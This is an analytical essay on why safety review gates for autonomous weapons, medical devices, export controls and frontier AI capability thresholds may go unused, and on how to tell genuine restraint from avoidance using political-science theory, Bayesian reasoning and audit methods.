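# Safety review gates that are never used: telling restraint from avoidance in weapons, medical devices, export controls and AI

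## What a review gate is, and the four examined here

A review gate is a rule that a project meeting stated conditions may not go ahead without a special review. Governments use such gates for weapons, medical devices and exports, and since 2023 the larger AI companies have written their own for their most capable models. Some gates have never, or almost never, led to a review. Others routinely lead to reviews at their lower tiers but never at the strictest one. An unused gate can mean that nobody built the dangerous thing it covers, or that somebody built it and called it something else.

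The plainest case is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which since November 2012 has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. In March 2019 a reporter asked whether the directive's waiver clause meant that secret programmes might already include lethal AI. Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith answered that up to then "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", as Breaking Defense reported in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019).

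If Smith was right, then in a little over six years nobody had told a weapons programme that it must go through the review. The statement does not explain why. In early 2023, Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed programme had combined a high degree of autonomy with the potential to kill, or any programme that did had received a waiver. The second explanation is less likely because Smith was answering a question about waivers. But the word "required" does not rule it out, since a weapon that the deputy secretary of defense has excused is no longer required to undergo the review. Other explanations are also possible, because several people handle a project before anyone reviews it.

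### How a gate works, step by step

Every gate has a trigger, the condition that makes the review compulsory. It may be a feature (a weapon can pick its own targets), a number (a chip's processing performance) or a judged capability (an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon). The rule itself can let a project skip review through an exemption, which excludes a class of projects in advance, or a waiver, which excuses one project that the rule covers. Somebody has to request a waiver and somebody senior has to sign it, so a document exists even if the public never sees it. An exempt project may leave no record except a lawyer's opinion that the rule did not apply.

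For a gate to work, someone has to notice that a project exists and classify it, deciding whether it meets the trigger and whether an exemption covers it. If the gate applies, someone has to refer the project to the reviewers. The reviewers then decide, and their decision has to bind, so that a refusal stops the work. A count of reviews includes only the projects that reached the reviewers. The count is therefore the same whether nobody noticed a project, an official classified it as exempt, an office classified it correctly but never referred it, or the project never existed.

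Officials may even fail to notice a project that might need review. In early 2019 the US Army posted a contracting notice for ATLAS, a targeting aid for ground combat vehicles. As far as Breaking Defense could establish, the Army had not officially told the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center about the programme, and the centre learned of it more or less by luck, when someone outside its staff spotted the notice online. This does not prove that a review was missed, because the centre was not one of the approving offices and the Army insisted that a human would always take the final decision to fire.

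Interpreting a count of zero also requires a denominator, the number of projects that could have triggered the gate. Zero reviews in six years would be unsurprising if only two projects were eligible, but would need explaining if two hundred were. The Pentagon has not published this number for autonomous weapons, and it depends on which systems are counted. Scores of Navy warships carry Aegis, a fire-control system that the crew can set to launch interceptor missiles on its own. The Navy's Phalanx and its Army offshoot C-RAM shoot down incoming missiles and rockets automatically. Including these systems would make the denominator large, but the directive exempts defensive systems of this sort, and without them the denominator could be zero.

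### The four regimes

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of its directive that took effect that January, makes review depend on whether a weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that the weapon will break off or ask for further input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed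 it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military technology, compared the process to a stop sign, where a driver halts, looks around and may then go.

Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised systems that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, provided they aim at equipment and not at people;
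- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same proviso;
- systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as radar jammers.

Cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms fall outside the directive. The exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, acquisition approval and legal review. The military service or agency developing a weapon classifies it first and must submit it if it needs approval. A working group of officials will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only on request. The directive also calls for acquisition guidance under which each finding that a weapon is exempt is documented, and those documents would be the nearest thing to an official denominator. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according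 to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Legal review is a separate gate that covers many more weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state that wants the weapon decides whether it counts as new and conducts the review itself, and the article does not require it to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires them for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon that never had a senior review may well have passed a legal review.

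The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the review gate for medical devices, which US law sorts into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices and some moderate-risk ones are exempt from review before sale. Most other moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the governing statute, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new classification for it. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, the strictest route, in which the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical evidence.

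The maker first decides what its product is for, whether it counts as a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs to. It sends the FDA a submission only if its own answers call for one. It can ask for the agency's view beforehand, and the agency can disagree later. Much depends on the intended use, so the wording of a label can move software from one regulatory route to another. The wording can also put software outside the FDA's reach, because in 2016 Congress removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a device.

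Exporters classify their own products too. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and many entries contain numerical limits. The exporter compares its product with the list and assigns a classification, though it can ask the bureau for a ruling. Whether it needs a licence depends on the classification, the destination, the customer and the end use. The bureau decides on licence applications, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part in reviewing them. Products that the rules cover but the list does not mention fall into a residual category, EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence. The limits for chips are public, so a designer can know before starting a design whether the product will exceed them.

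AI companies wrote the newest gates for themselves, and each company builds, classifies and reviews its own models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Staff assess whether a model has reached a threshold, largely from tests they choose and run, sometimes with help from outside testers, and company leaders decide. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out, and it means the policy does not require the stronger safeguards.

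The four gates differ in how often they are used. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons has no publicly known use. The FDA handles thousands of 510(k) submissions a year, and the Commerce Department handles tens of thousands of licence applications. AI companies test their major models against their thresholds, and in 2025 some began to apply stronger safeguards against biological misuse. In these three regimes, only a tier or category stays empty. At the end of 2025, for instance, OpenAI had not placed any model at "Critical", the top level of its framework. Researchers can compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones where reviews are common, but they have no public reviewed case for the Pentagon's gate.

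### Why a gate may stand unused

Several explanations can be true at once, sometimes for the same project. The autonomous weapons directive is a useful example because people have proposed nearly all of these explanations for it.

Perhaps no eligible weapon existed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development. This explanation is more plausible because the review starts late in a weapon's development. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense pointed out that the most advanced American programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still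 in that phase. But missing technology cannot be the full explanation. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the definition that the Pentagon wrote two decades later.

Restraint means that people could have created the hazard and did not, or created it only with the required protections. In 2019, a Breaking Defense reporter concluded that the military was not building killer robots because it did not want any. Every officer and official the reporter had asked over at least eight years said they wanted AI to help soldiers, not replace them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on such weapons, was unpersuaded, arguing that stating an intention is different from having one.

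Reclassification places a project in a category that needs no review while its hazard stays the same. It can be very hard to tell from restraint. Just Security argues that Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, could by some measures count as autonomous weapons. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a human operator must make the final call on each engagement, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. This is restraint, achieved through design and procedure, if the operator really decides, but the hazard remains if the operator has four seconds and approves whatever appears on the screen. The 2023 directive withholds the exemption from any semi-autonomous weapon that also has a mode "intended" for autonomous operation. That makes reclassification harder, but the classification still depends on the developer's account of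 its own plans.

The word "selected" raises a similar difficulty. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as one model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for them one by one. The answer determines whether a swarm designed to do so is semi-autonomous, and so exempt, or needs three senior signatures.

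Narrowing a definition changes the rule instead of the project, so that fewer projects need review. The 2023 revision added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it extended the older exemption for defensive systems to networked ones located away from the site they protect. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover a great deal, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target humans, although tanks usually have humans inside. The revision cannot explain the absence of reviews in 2019, but it could make reviews rarer after 2023.

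Project avoidance is dropping, moving or redesigning a project to escape review. It is hard to identify because it depends on motive. A team that removes an autonomous mode because commanders distrust it ends up with the same weapon as a team that removes it to save a year of paperwork. A programme could also avoid review by staying experimental, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises. Breaking Defense reports no sign that any programme has done so for that reason.

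Other projects met the trigger but went ahead without review, either through a waiver or because nobody referred them. The deputy secretary may waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. The waiver does not cover the legal review that the directive separately requires. People can also fail to refer a project without acting in bad faith. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 text it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do, who do I talk to". A programme manager might well have concluded that the rule did not apply to them.

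The remaining possibility is that reviews took place without the public hearing of them. Smith's answer is evidence against this for the years up to March 2019, but the Pentagon has since stopped giving such answers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a senior defence official said in August 2023 that the department had started the process under the new text and that the details were "not unclassified". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and must notify Congress of any waiver. Congress could therefore have a record of a completed review even though none is publicly known.

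## What the absence of reviews can and cannot prove

Almost every explanation for an unused gate predicts the same public record of no reviews. Political scientists faced this problem long before anyone wrote rules for autonomous weapons, when they tried to work out whether a parliament or committee that rarely intervenes is in charge or being ignored. Their answers apply fairly well to review gates. One large difference is that most reviewers, unlike a parliament, can't intervene until someone sends them a project.

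### Power that leaves no trace

In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) described what he called the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust in advance to what a powerful group would do, so the group's power shapes their choices but rarely shows in an open clash. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was once asked how far public opinion influenced British foreign policy. He could name one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the office had had to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Foreign Office staff considered almost daily how the public and Parliament would take a given move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to retreat.

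This influence is not always beneficial. Friedrich's other example is Lord Grey, the foreign secretary in 1914, who hesitated to make clear whether Britain would fight beside France and Russia because he feared the reaction of Liberal voters and expected the cabinet to fall. Friedrich, like Crowe, considered the hesitation a disastrous mistake.

A review gate could stop an autonomous weapon without anyone holding a review, because an engineer who expects three senior officials to refuse an autonomous mode may leave it out of the design.

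With this reasoning, any absence of reviews could be taken as proof that the reviewers have power. Friedrich's wording guards against that, because the rule applies only where observers have seen "one or more instances" of a reversed decision and can trace the reversal to somebody. The Foreign Office had such a reversal over Venezuela. The FDA turns down some submissions and the Commerce Department some licence applications, so their applicants have refusals to learn from. The public knows of no such refusal for an autonomous weapon, so Friedrich's rule gives no reason to presume that fear of one shaped any design. Such fear may still have had an effect, since programme managers can guess what three very senior officials would dislike, but showing this would take design documents or testimony.

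Friedrich wrote about strong overseers, whereas *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) is about people strong enough to keep a question from reaching any overseer. Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought the political scientists were missing something because they studied only actual decisions. Robert Dahl, for instance, had looked at who got their way in New Haven over redevelopment, schools and party nominations. That method overlooks anyone whose power lies in limiting debate to safe subjects. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. The minutes of that meeting would look the same if the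 professor had no objection to the policy.

A programme manager or staff lawyer might suspect that a weapon needs senior approval and decide not to ask for it. A count of zero reviews would then reflect the power of the people whose projects the gate was meant to check.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, granted that the idea of nondecisions points to things researchers neglect, but objected that nobody had made it into a usable tool. The idea does not distinguish silence that somebody covertly arranges from silence that results from an institution's habits and procedures, which favour some questions over others. A manager whose superior said to keep quiet and a manager who never realised that the rule applied both send the reviewers nothing, but clearer instructions would help only with the second. Debnam also complained that the approach encourages researchers to worry over the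 minutiae of political action. For an unused gate, minutiae such as a draft referral that nobody sent or an email asking whether the directive applies may be the best evidence available.

### The idle overseer

The most useful work on the problem concerns the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. By the early 1980s many critics held that Congress had lost control of regulatory agencies, because committees seldom held oversight hearings, approved appointments and budgets with little scrutiny, and knew little about what agencies did. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran replied that the same facts are consistent with Congress being in control. Congress can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments before they become public, and have its staff monitor the agency informally. On this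 view, hearings are a "club behind the door", a threat held in reserve for agencies that get out of hand, and Congress needs to hold fewer of them when the threat is effective.

This is a case of observational equivalence, in which two theories predict the same observations, so we cannot use those observations to tell which theory is right. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, 2009) describes two extremes that look identical, an agent that always obeys and so is never punished, and an agent that nobody can control.

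The fact that a weapon goes unused is not by itself evidence of its power, because a weapon that did not work would go unused too. An essay from AIER, a free-market think tank, compares the powers of Congress to nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since August 1945, and goes too far in arguing that the lack of any need to use a weapon is evidence of its power. Nuclear deterrence rests partly on the weapons' use in 1945, and Congress has demonstrated its powers too. In autumn 1979 it publicly attacked the FTC and halted several of its investigations. The following spring it let the agency's funding lapse, which left the FTC two days to close down. Congress then restored the money, and over the next year and a half the FTC dropped nearly all its controversial rulemakings and antitrust suits.

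Weingast and Moran tested a point on which the two theories differ, rather than counting hearings. The FTC's choice of cases should shift with the views of the relevant senators if Congress controls the agency, but not if the agency is independent. They measured the views of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives legislators. These ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

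Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of FTC cases came under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law then in favour, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members who sat in 1977 had served on the subcommittee before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 by 1979, while that of the full Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The new members inherited an agency still working through cases that their predecessors had encouraged. On this reading, the FTC was at odds with its overseers in 1979 because voters had replaced them, not because the agency had escaped their control. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, set out the full model and again found systematic congressional influence.

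The main objection is that agreement can be mistaken for control. Caughey and colleagues note that politicians' preferences may shift because officials persuaded them, which would mean the officials influenced the politicians. They add that the method works only for issues that are already publicly controversial, so it misses intimidation behind the scenes. The FTC's history gives the objection some support. Michael Pertschuk, who became its chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the consumer legislation that the agency enforced. Pertschuk and the old subcommittee could have wanted the same things without either controlling the other.

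The statistics also had weaknesses. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, an archived set of graduate students' notes that warns readers not to rely on it, the problems were serious enough that Weingast and Moran redid the study with Randall Calvert. The basic point is logical and does not depend on the statistics. An inactive overseer may be powerful or irrelevant, and inactivity cannot show which. Real cases may also fall between the two. Calvert and Weingast (1982), in *Runaway Bureaucracy and Congressional Oversight*, used the FTC to show how hard it can be to distinguish autonomy from control.

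The theory that the threat of review alone keeps agencies in line also doesn't easily explain why hearings happen at all. *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (McGrath 2012) models a committee that leaves an agency alone if the two want roughly the same thing or if a hearing would take too many resources. Beyond some threshold, hearings become more likely as disagreement grows, and also as the committee gains expertise, which makes hearings easier to hold. Data on the hearings of 40 standing committees from 1947 to 2006 supported the model. An absence of reviews can therefore mean either that the two sides agree or that reviews take too many resources, and we can tell which by seeing whether reviews begin when disagreement or capacity increases. A gate that remains unused while developers and reviewers increasingly disagree deserves suspicion.

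Holding a hearing also seems to have an effect beyond the threat of one. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress had held a hearing on them. If agencies had already anticipated everything Congress might do, a hearing should have made little difference.

These results support the case for an unused review gate less than they may seem to. Congress has staff who watch agencies informally, and it can call a hearing on its own initiative, so it may know what agencies are doing even when it holds no hearings. The Pentagon's senior reviewers depend largely on referrals, so a lack of reviews could mean either that they know there are no problems or that they haven't been told what is being developed.

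One way around this problem is to ask the people who would be anticipating a review. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed federal executives about political influence on their agencies. A similar survey could ask weapons engineers or AI developers whether the prospect of a review had ever changed a design. Some would exaggerate their own restraint, and for others an honest answer would mean admitting to evasion, so researchers would have to check the answers against the designs.

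### Which cases reach the reviewers

Even when a review gate is used often, its cases are a biased sample, because somebody chose which ones to send. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, models this effect in courts. In their model, each side in a lawsuit estimates how the court would rule. If the facts lie far to one side of the legal standard, both sides expect the same result and settle to save the cost of a trial. Most disputes that go to trial are close ones, where the estimates differ. If the two sides have equal stakes, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the estimates become more accurate, wherever the legal standard lies. A 50% win rate at trial therefore reveals almost nothing about how many of all disputes had merit.

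The main objection to the model is that it assumes both sides have equally good information. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1996 that if one side knows more than the other, plaintiffs could win any proportion of trials. The trial record is still a selected sample, but nobody can say in advance which way it is biased.

Review gates are an extreme case of unequal information, because the developer knows the product best and there is usually no opponent to bring a doubtful case to the reviewers. Developers will tend to submit projects they expect to be approved or could not have kept quiet about. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence about the projects they never submitted.

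Priest and Klein's reasoning suggests one check. If a rule is vague and many projects lie close to its line, people should disagree in good faith about some of them, and a few of those disagreements should reach the reviewers. If none ever does, either everyone agrees on where the line is, which is hard to believe of a word like "selected" in the weapons directive, or someone, usually the developer, is settling the doubtful cases before review.

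### How far a zero should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how little a count of zero reviews changes the odds between two explanations when both make it about equally likely. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The example below uses invented numbers and allows only two explanations, restraint and avoidance. Avoidance here means any way of getting a hazardous project past the gate without a review.

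| Evidence, in order | Probability if restraint | Probability if avoidance | Probability of restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | n/a | n/a | 50% |
| Zero reviews | 95% | 90% | about 51% |
| Then a search finds unreviewed products with trigger features | 5% | 60% | about 8% |
| Or the same search finds none | 95% | 40% | about 71% |

Finding zero reviews barely changes the odds because it is almost equally likely under restraint (0.95) and avoidance (0.90). The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which moves the probability of restraint from 50% to about 51%. If the product search then finds unreviewed products with trigger features, the odds on restraint drop from about 1.06 to about 0.09, because that finding is twelve times as likely under avoidance. (The 5% chance of it under restraint allows for a searcher who misreads a specification or overlooks an exemption.) After both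 findings, someone who began 90% sure of restraint would be about 44% sure.

The most disputable assumption is the 95% chance of zero reviews under restraint. Restrained developers who build the hazardous thing with the required protections do go through the gate. If several such projects were likely, a restrained industry would produce some reviews, and a long period without any would be surprising. If the chance of zero reviews under restraint is 50% instead of 95%, the absence of reviews alone lowers the probability of restraint from 50% to about 36%. An empty record can therefore count slightly for restraint or noticeably against it, depending on how many projects would have needed review.

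### The rule of three

If we know how many projects were examined, we can calculate how much a count of zero rules out. Suppose an inspector takes a random sample of n unreviewed projects, checks each one properly, and finds none that should have had a review. If the true proportion of wrongly unreviewed projects is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

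If a random sample of 30 unreviewed projects contains none that should have been reviewed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all unreviewed projects that should have been is about 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). For a sample of 300, it is about 1%. So even after 30 clean results, one unreviewed project in a dozen could have needed review, which may be far too many if the projects are weapons.

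The rule also assumes that the check would catch every bad case. If an inspector who reads only the paperwork catches half of them, the bound for 30 projects roughly doubles, to about 20%. If the developer picks the 30 projects, the calculation applies at best to the kind of project developers like to show. If only 30 projects exist and the inspector checks them all, there is no sampling error, but the inspector may still have missed something.

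We can't calculate a bound when n is unknown, as in the Pentagon's 2019 statement. With n = 3, the formula gives a bound of 100%, which is uninformative, and the exact bound of 63% is hardly better. Even a large n would help only if the checks were sound, because a service that wrongly classifies every swarm as semi-autonomous can classify hundreds of them and report zero each time.

### Three ways to lose a project

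Sometimes the best evidence that a review gate has worked is an abandoned project. A military service might cancel three drone projects in the year after a new review rule takes effect, before any of them reaches the reviewers.

The first drone would have hunted vehicles over a wide area with no reliable way of telling an army lorry from an ambulance, and its managers dropped it because they expected the reviewers to reject it. The reviewers would have approved the second, which had sound protections, but its small team could not spare a year to prepare for the review. The third went to a contractor abroad, who finished it without review and sold it. The service recorded all three in its files as cancelled before review.

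The test is whether the hazard fell. Dropping the drone that could not recognise an ambulance lowered it, which is the kind of anticipated reaction Friedrich described and the effect the rule was meant to have. Dropping the well-protected drone hardly lowered the hazard, and may have raised it if the service kept using a cruder weapon instead. The drone that went abroad is as dangerous as before, or more so if its new owner is less careful. A defender of the gate could truthfully report three cancellations, but only one of them made anybody safer.

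To tell restraint from avoidance, investigators have to look outside the institution that runs the gate. They have to follow the engineers, designs and customers, and estimate what the reviewers would have decided. If six of ten dropped projects reappear elsewhere, the gate prevented at most four harmful projects, and fewer if some of those four were harmless.

It also helps to choose a harm that people can count whether or not a review takes place. Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* matches congressional hearings to improper payments to contractors and clients, which Congress has tried to reduce since the early 2000s. Agencies make these payments whether or not a committee is asking about them. For dangerous weapons and AI models there is no comparable count, because the harm may be rare, secret or still in the future, so researchers have to use the products' features as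 a stand-in.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict the same number of reviews, but they make different predictions about the products in use, whether rules change just before a project would trigger them, and whether products cluster just below a numerical limit (known as bunching). They also make different predictions about what an auditor would find in a sample of exempted projects and how developers behave after a rule changes. Researchers can study that behavior by comparing affected projects with similar unaffected ones, a method called difference-in-differences.

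Restraint is particularly hard to interpret in the last of these comparisons. While the gate is in place, developers who hold back for their own reasons may look identical to those who hold back because of it. If the government relaxes the gate, only the first group will continue to hold back, so the gate is redundant for them but essential for the second group. The table lists what to expect if one explanation dominates.

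| Explanation | Fielded products | Timing of rule changes | Clustering near limits | Exemption records | Behaviour after the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eligible project | None has the trigger feature | Unrelated to particular projects | None | Few, with no close calls | Little changes until the technology matures |
| Restraint | The hazard is absent, or present only with the required protections | Unrelated to particular projects | None beyond what engineering and demand explain | Reasons match how the products work | A looser rule brings the hazard only if the gate was holding developers back |
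| Reclassification | Trigger features appear in products with exempt labels | Unrelated, unless officials act to close a loophole | Descriptions crowd around exempt wording | Many, with stock reasons that the products contradict | Closing one exempt category sends projects into another |
| Narrowed definition | Some products would have met the old trigger but not the new one | Shortly before a known project would need review | Products appear between the old line and the new one | Fewer, because fewer projects need an exemption | Reviews fall after the narrowing and rise if the old text returns |
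| Project avoidance | Features are missing or trimmed, and similar products may appear elsewhere | Redesigns and cancellations follow the announcement of a rule | Strong where the trigger is a number, with a gap just above it | Few, because redesigned products really do fall outside the rule | Designs move to the new limit, and dropped features return if the rule loosens |
| Waiver or missed referral | Trigger features are present without a review | Unrelated to particular projects | None | Signed waivers, or no file at all | Clearer instructions produce referrals without any new kind of product |
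| Unpublished reviews | Trigger features are present, with the required protections | Unrelated to particular projects | None | Confidential approvals or refusals | Public counts change only when disclosure rules do |

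## Official statements and records: autonomous weapons review

The public record of the Pentagon's senior review consists of two versions of the directive, a handful of answers to reporters and campaigners, and some laws that require the department to report to Congress. None of it mentions a weapon that went through the review. But the directive's wording shows how a weapon can lawfully skip the review, and a few well-known weapons show which of these ways the services have used.

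### The directive as a decision tree

Suppose an Army office wants a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks vehicles. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), its staff face five questions:

1. Is it a weapon that the directive covers? A drone that carries only cameras is outside the directive, and the same drone with a warhead is inside it.
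2. Once switched on, can it select and engage targets with no further input? A supervisor with a stop button does not change the answer, because the weapon would still fire if the supervisor did nothing. It counts as semi-autonomous only if its makers intend it to attack nothing except what an operator has selected.
3. Does an exemption cover its intended use? Hunting vehicles is not defending a base or a ship, so an autonomous version of this drone gets no exemption.
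4. Does an earlier approval cover it? A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.
5. Has the deputy secretary of defense waived the review?

A drone that is not exempted at any of these points needs two approvals. Before formal development, the reviewing officials verify seven requirements, mostly about design and plans, including that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they verify seven more, mostly about performance. By then, tests under realistic conditions must have shown that the weapon is reliable and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

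The organisation that wants the weapon answers the first four questions itself. Three of the answers depend partly on what somebody intends, and they can also depend on tactics. For example, a homing missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded strait, might attack a ship that nobody had selected.

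Commanders must get the senior officials' approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A weapon may therefore need a review years after it enters service, because somebody in the field wants to use it differently. An office that counts only new development programmes would miss these cases.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
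|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Design must prevent the weapon from choosing new targets if it loses its link | Exempt if no mode is intended for autonomous operation |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, such as one tank formation; a model of tank is too general |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Local defence of crewed installations and platforms | Adds networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
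| Points to verify across both reviews | 11 | 14 |
| Grounds for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may ask for a waiver | The three reviewing officials | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review | The waiver clause expressly protects it | The waiver clause does not mention it, but a separate duty to conduct it remains |
| Record of an exemption | No requirement | Acquisition guidance must require one before development and again before fielding |

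Defining a "specific target group" made it harder to call a weapon semi-autonomous, and the documentation rule required records that the 2012 text did not. But the new exemptions and the looser waiver made review easier to avoid.

The lost-link rule mattered because enemies jam radio links, and jamming is the main military reason to let a drone choose targets for itself. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, an inspector could check the rule by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The 2023 test depends on the operating mode the drone's makers intended. If they intend the drone to pick its own targets when jammed, both texts require a review. If the software could do so but the makers describe that as an unused capability, the drone still loses its exemption from review under the 2012 wording but arguably keeps it under the 2023 wording.

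Human Rights Watch also objected that tests no longer had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, only to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. That change affects how strict a review is, rather than which weapons need one.

The 2012 directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022, and the department requires its offices to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Horowitz, who ran the revision, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven it. If officials had narrowed the rule to spare a particular project, they would probably have revised it shortly before that project needed review, but the ten-year schedule explains the timing well without such a motive. It does not explain the changes in content, since the department could have reissued the old text with new job titles. Nobody has publicly explained which planned weapons, if any, the added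 exemptions were for.

### From "none" to "no comment"

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. The same month, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, issued a primer that found no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review, in the wording Human Rights Watch quotes. The primer's stated reason was that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. Because the finding was inferred from the absence of known weapons, it adds little to the spokesperson's answer.

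The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* no longer contains that finding. It records only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has already developed lethal autonomous weapons.

The official answers had changed by then. On 30 January 2023, five days after the revised directive took effect, campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process. The official said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they should be reviewed, but could not comment on individual systems. Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer, and a spokesperson repeated it by email in September.

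By October, DefenseScoop had asked again whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapon, and whether declining to say was now official policy. The spokesperson had nothing to add about systems that "have gone through or are currently going through" the review process, and did not explain why.

The campaigners and reporters had asked about more than particular weapons. The department could have given a total without naming any weapon, as it had been willing to do in 2019. Officials could reply that even a total is sensitive when it is this small, because a rival who saw it change from zero to one would know that the United States had started work on something new. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell what the secrecy means.

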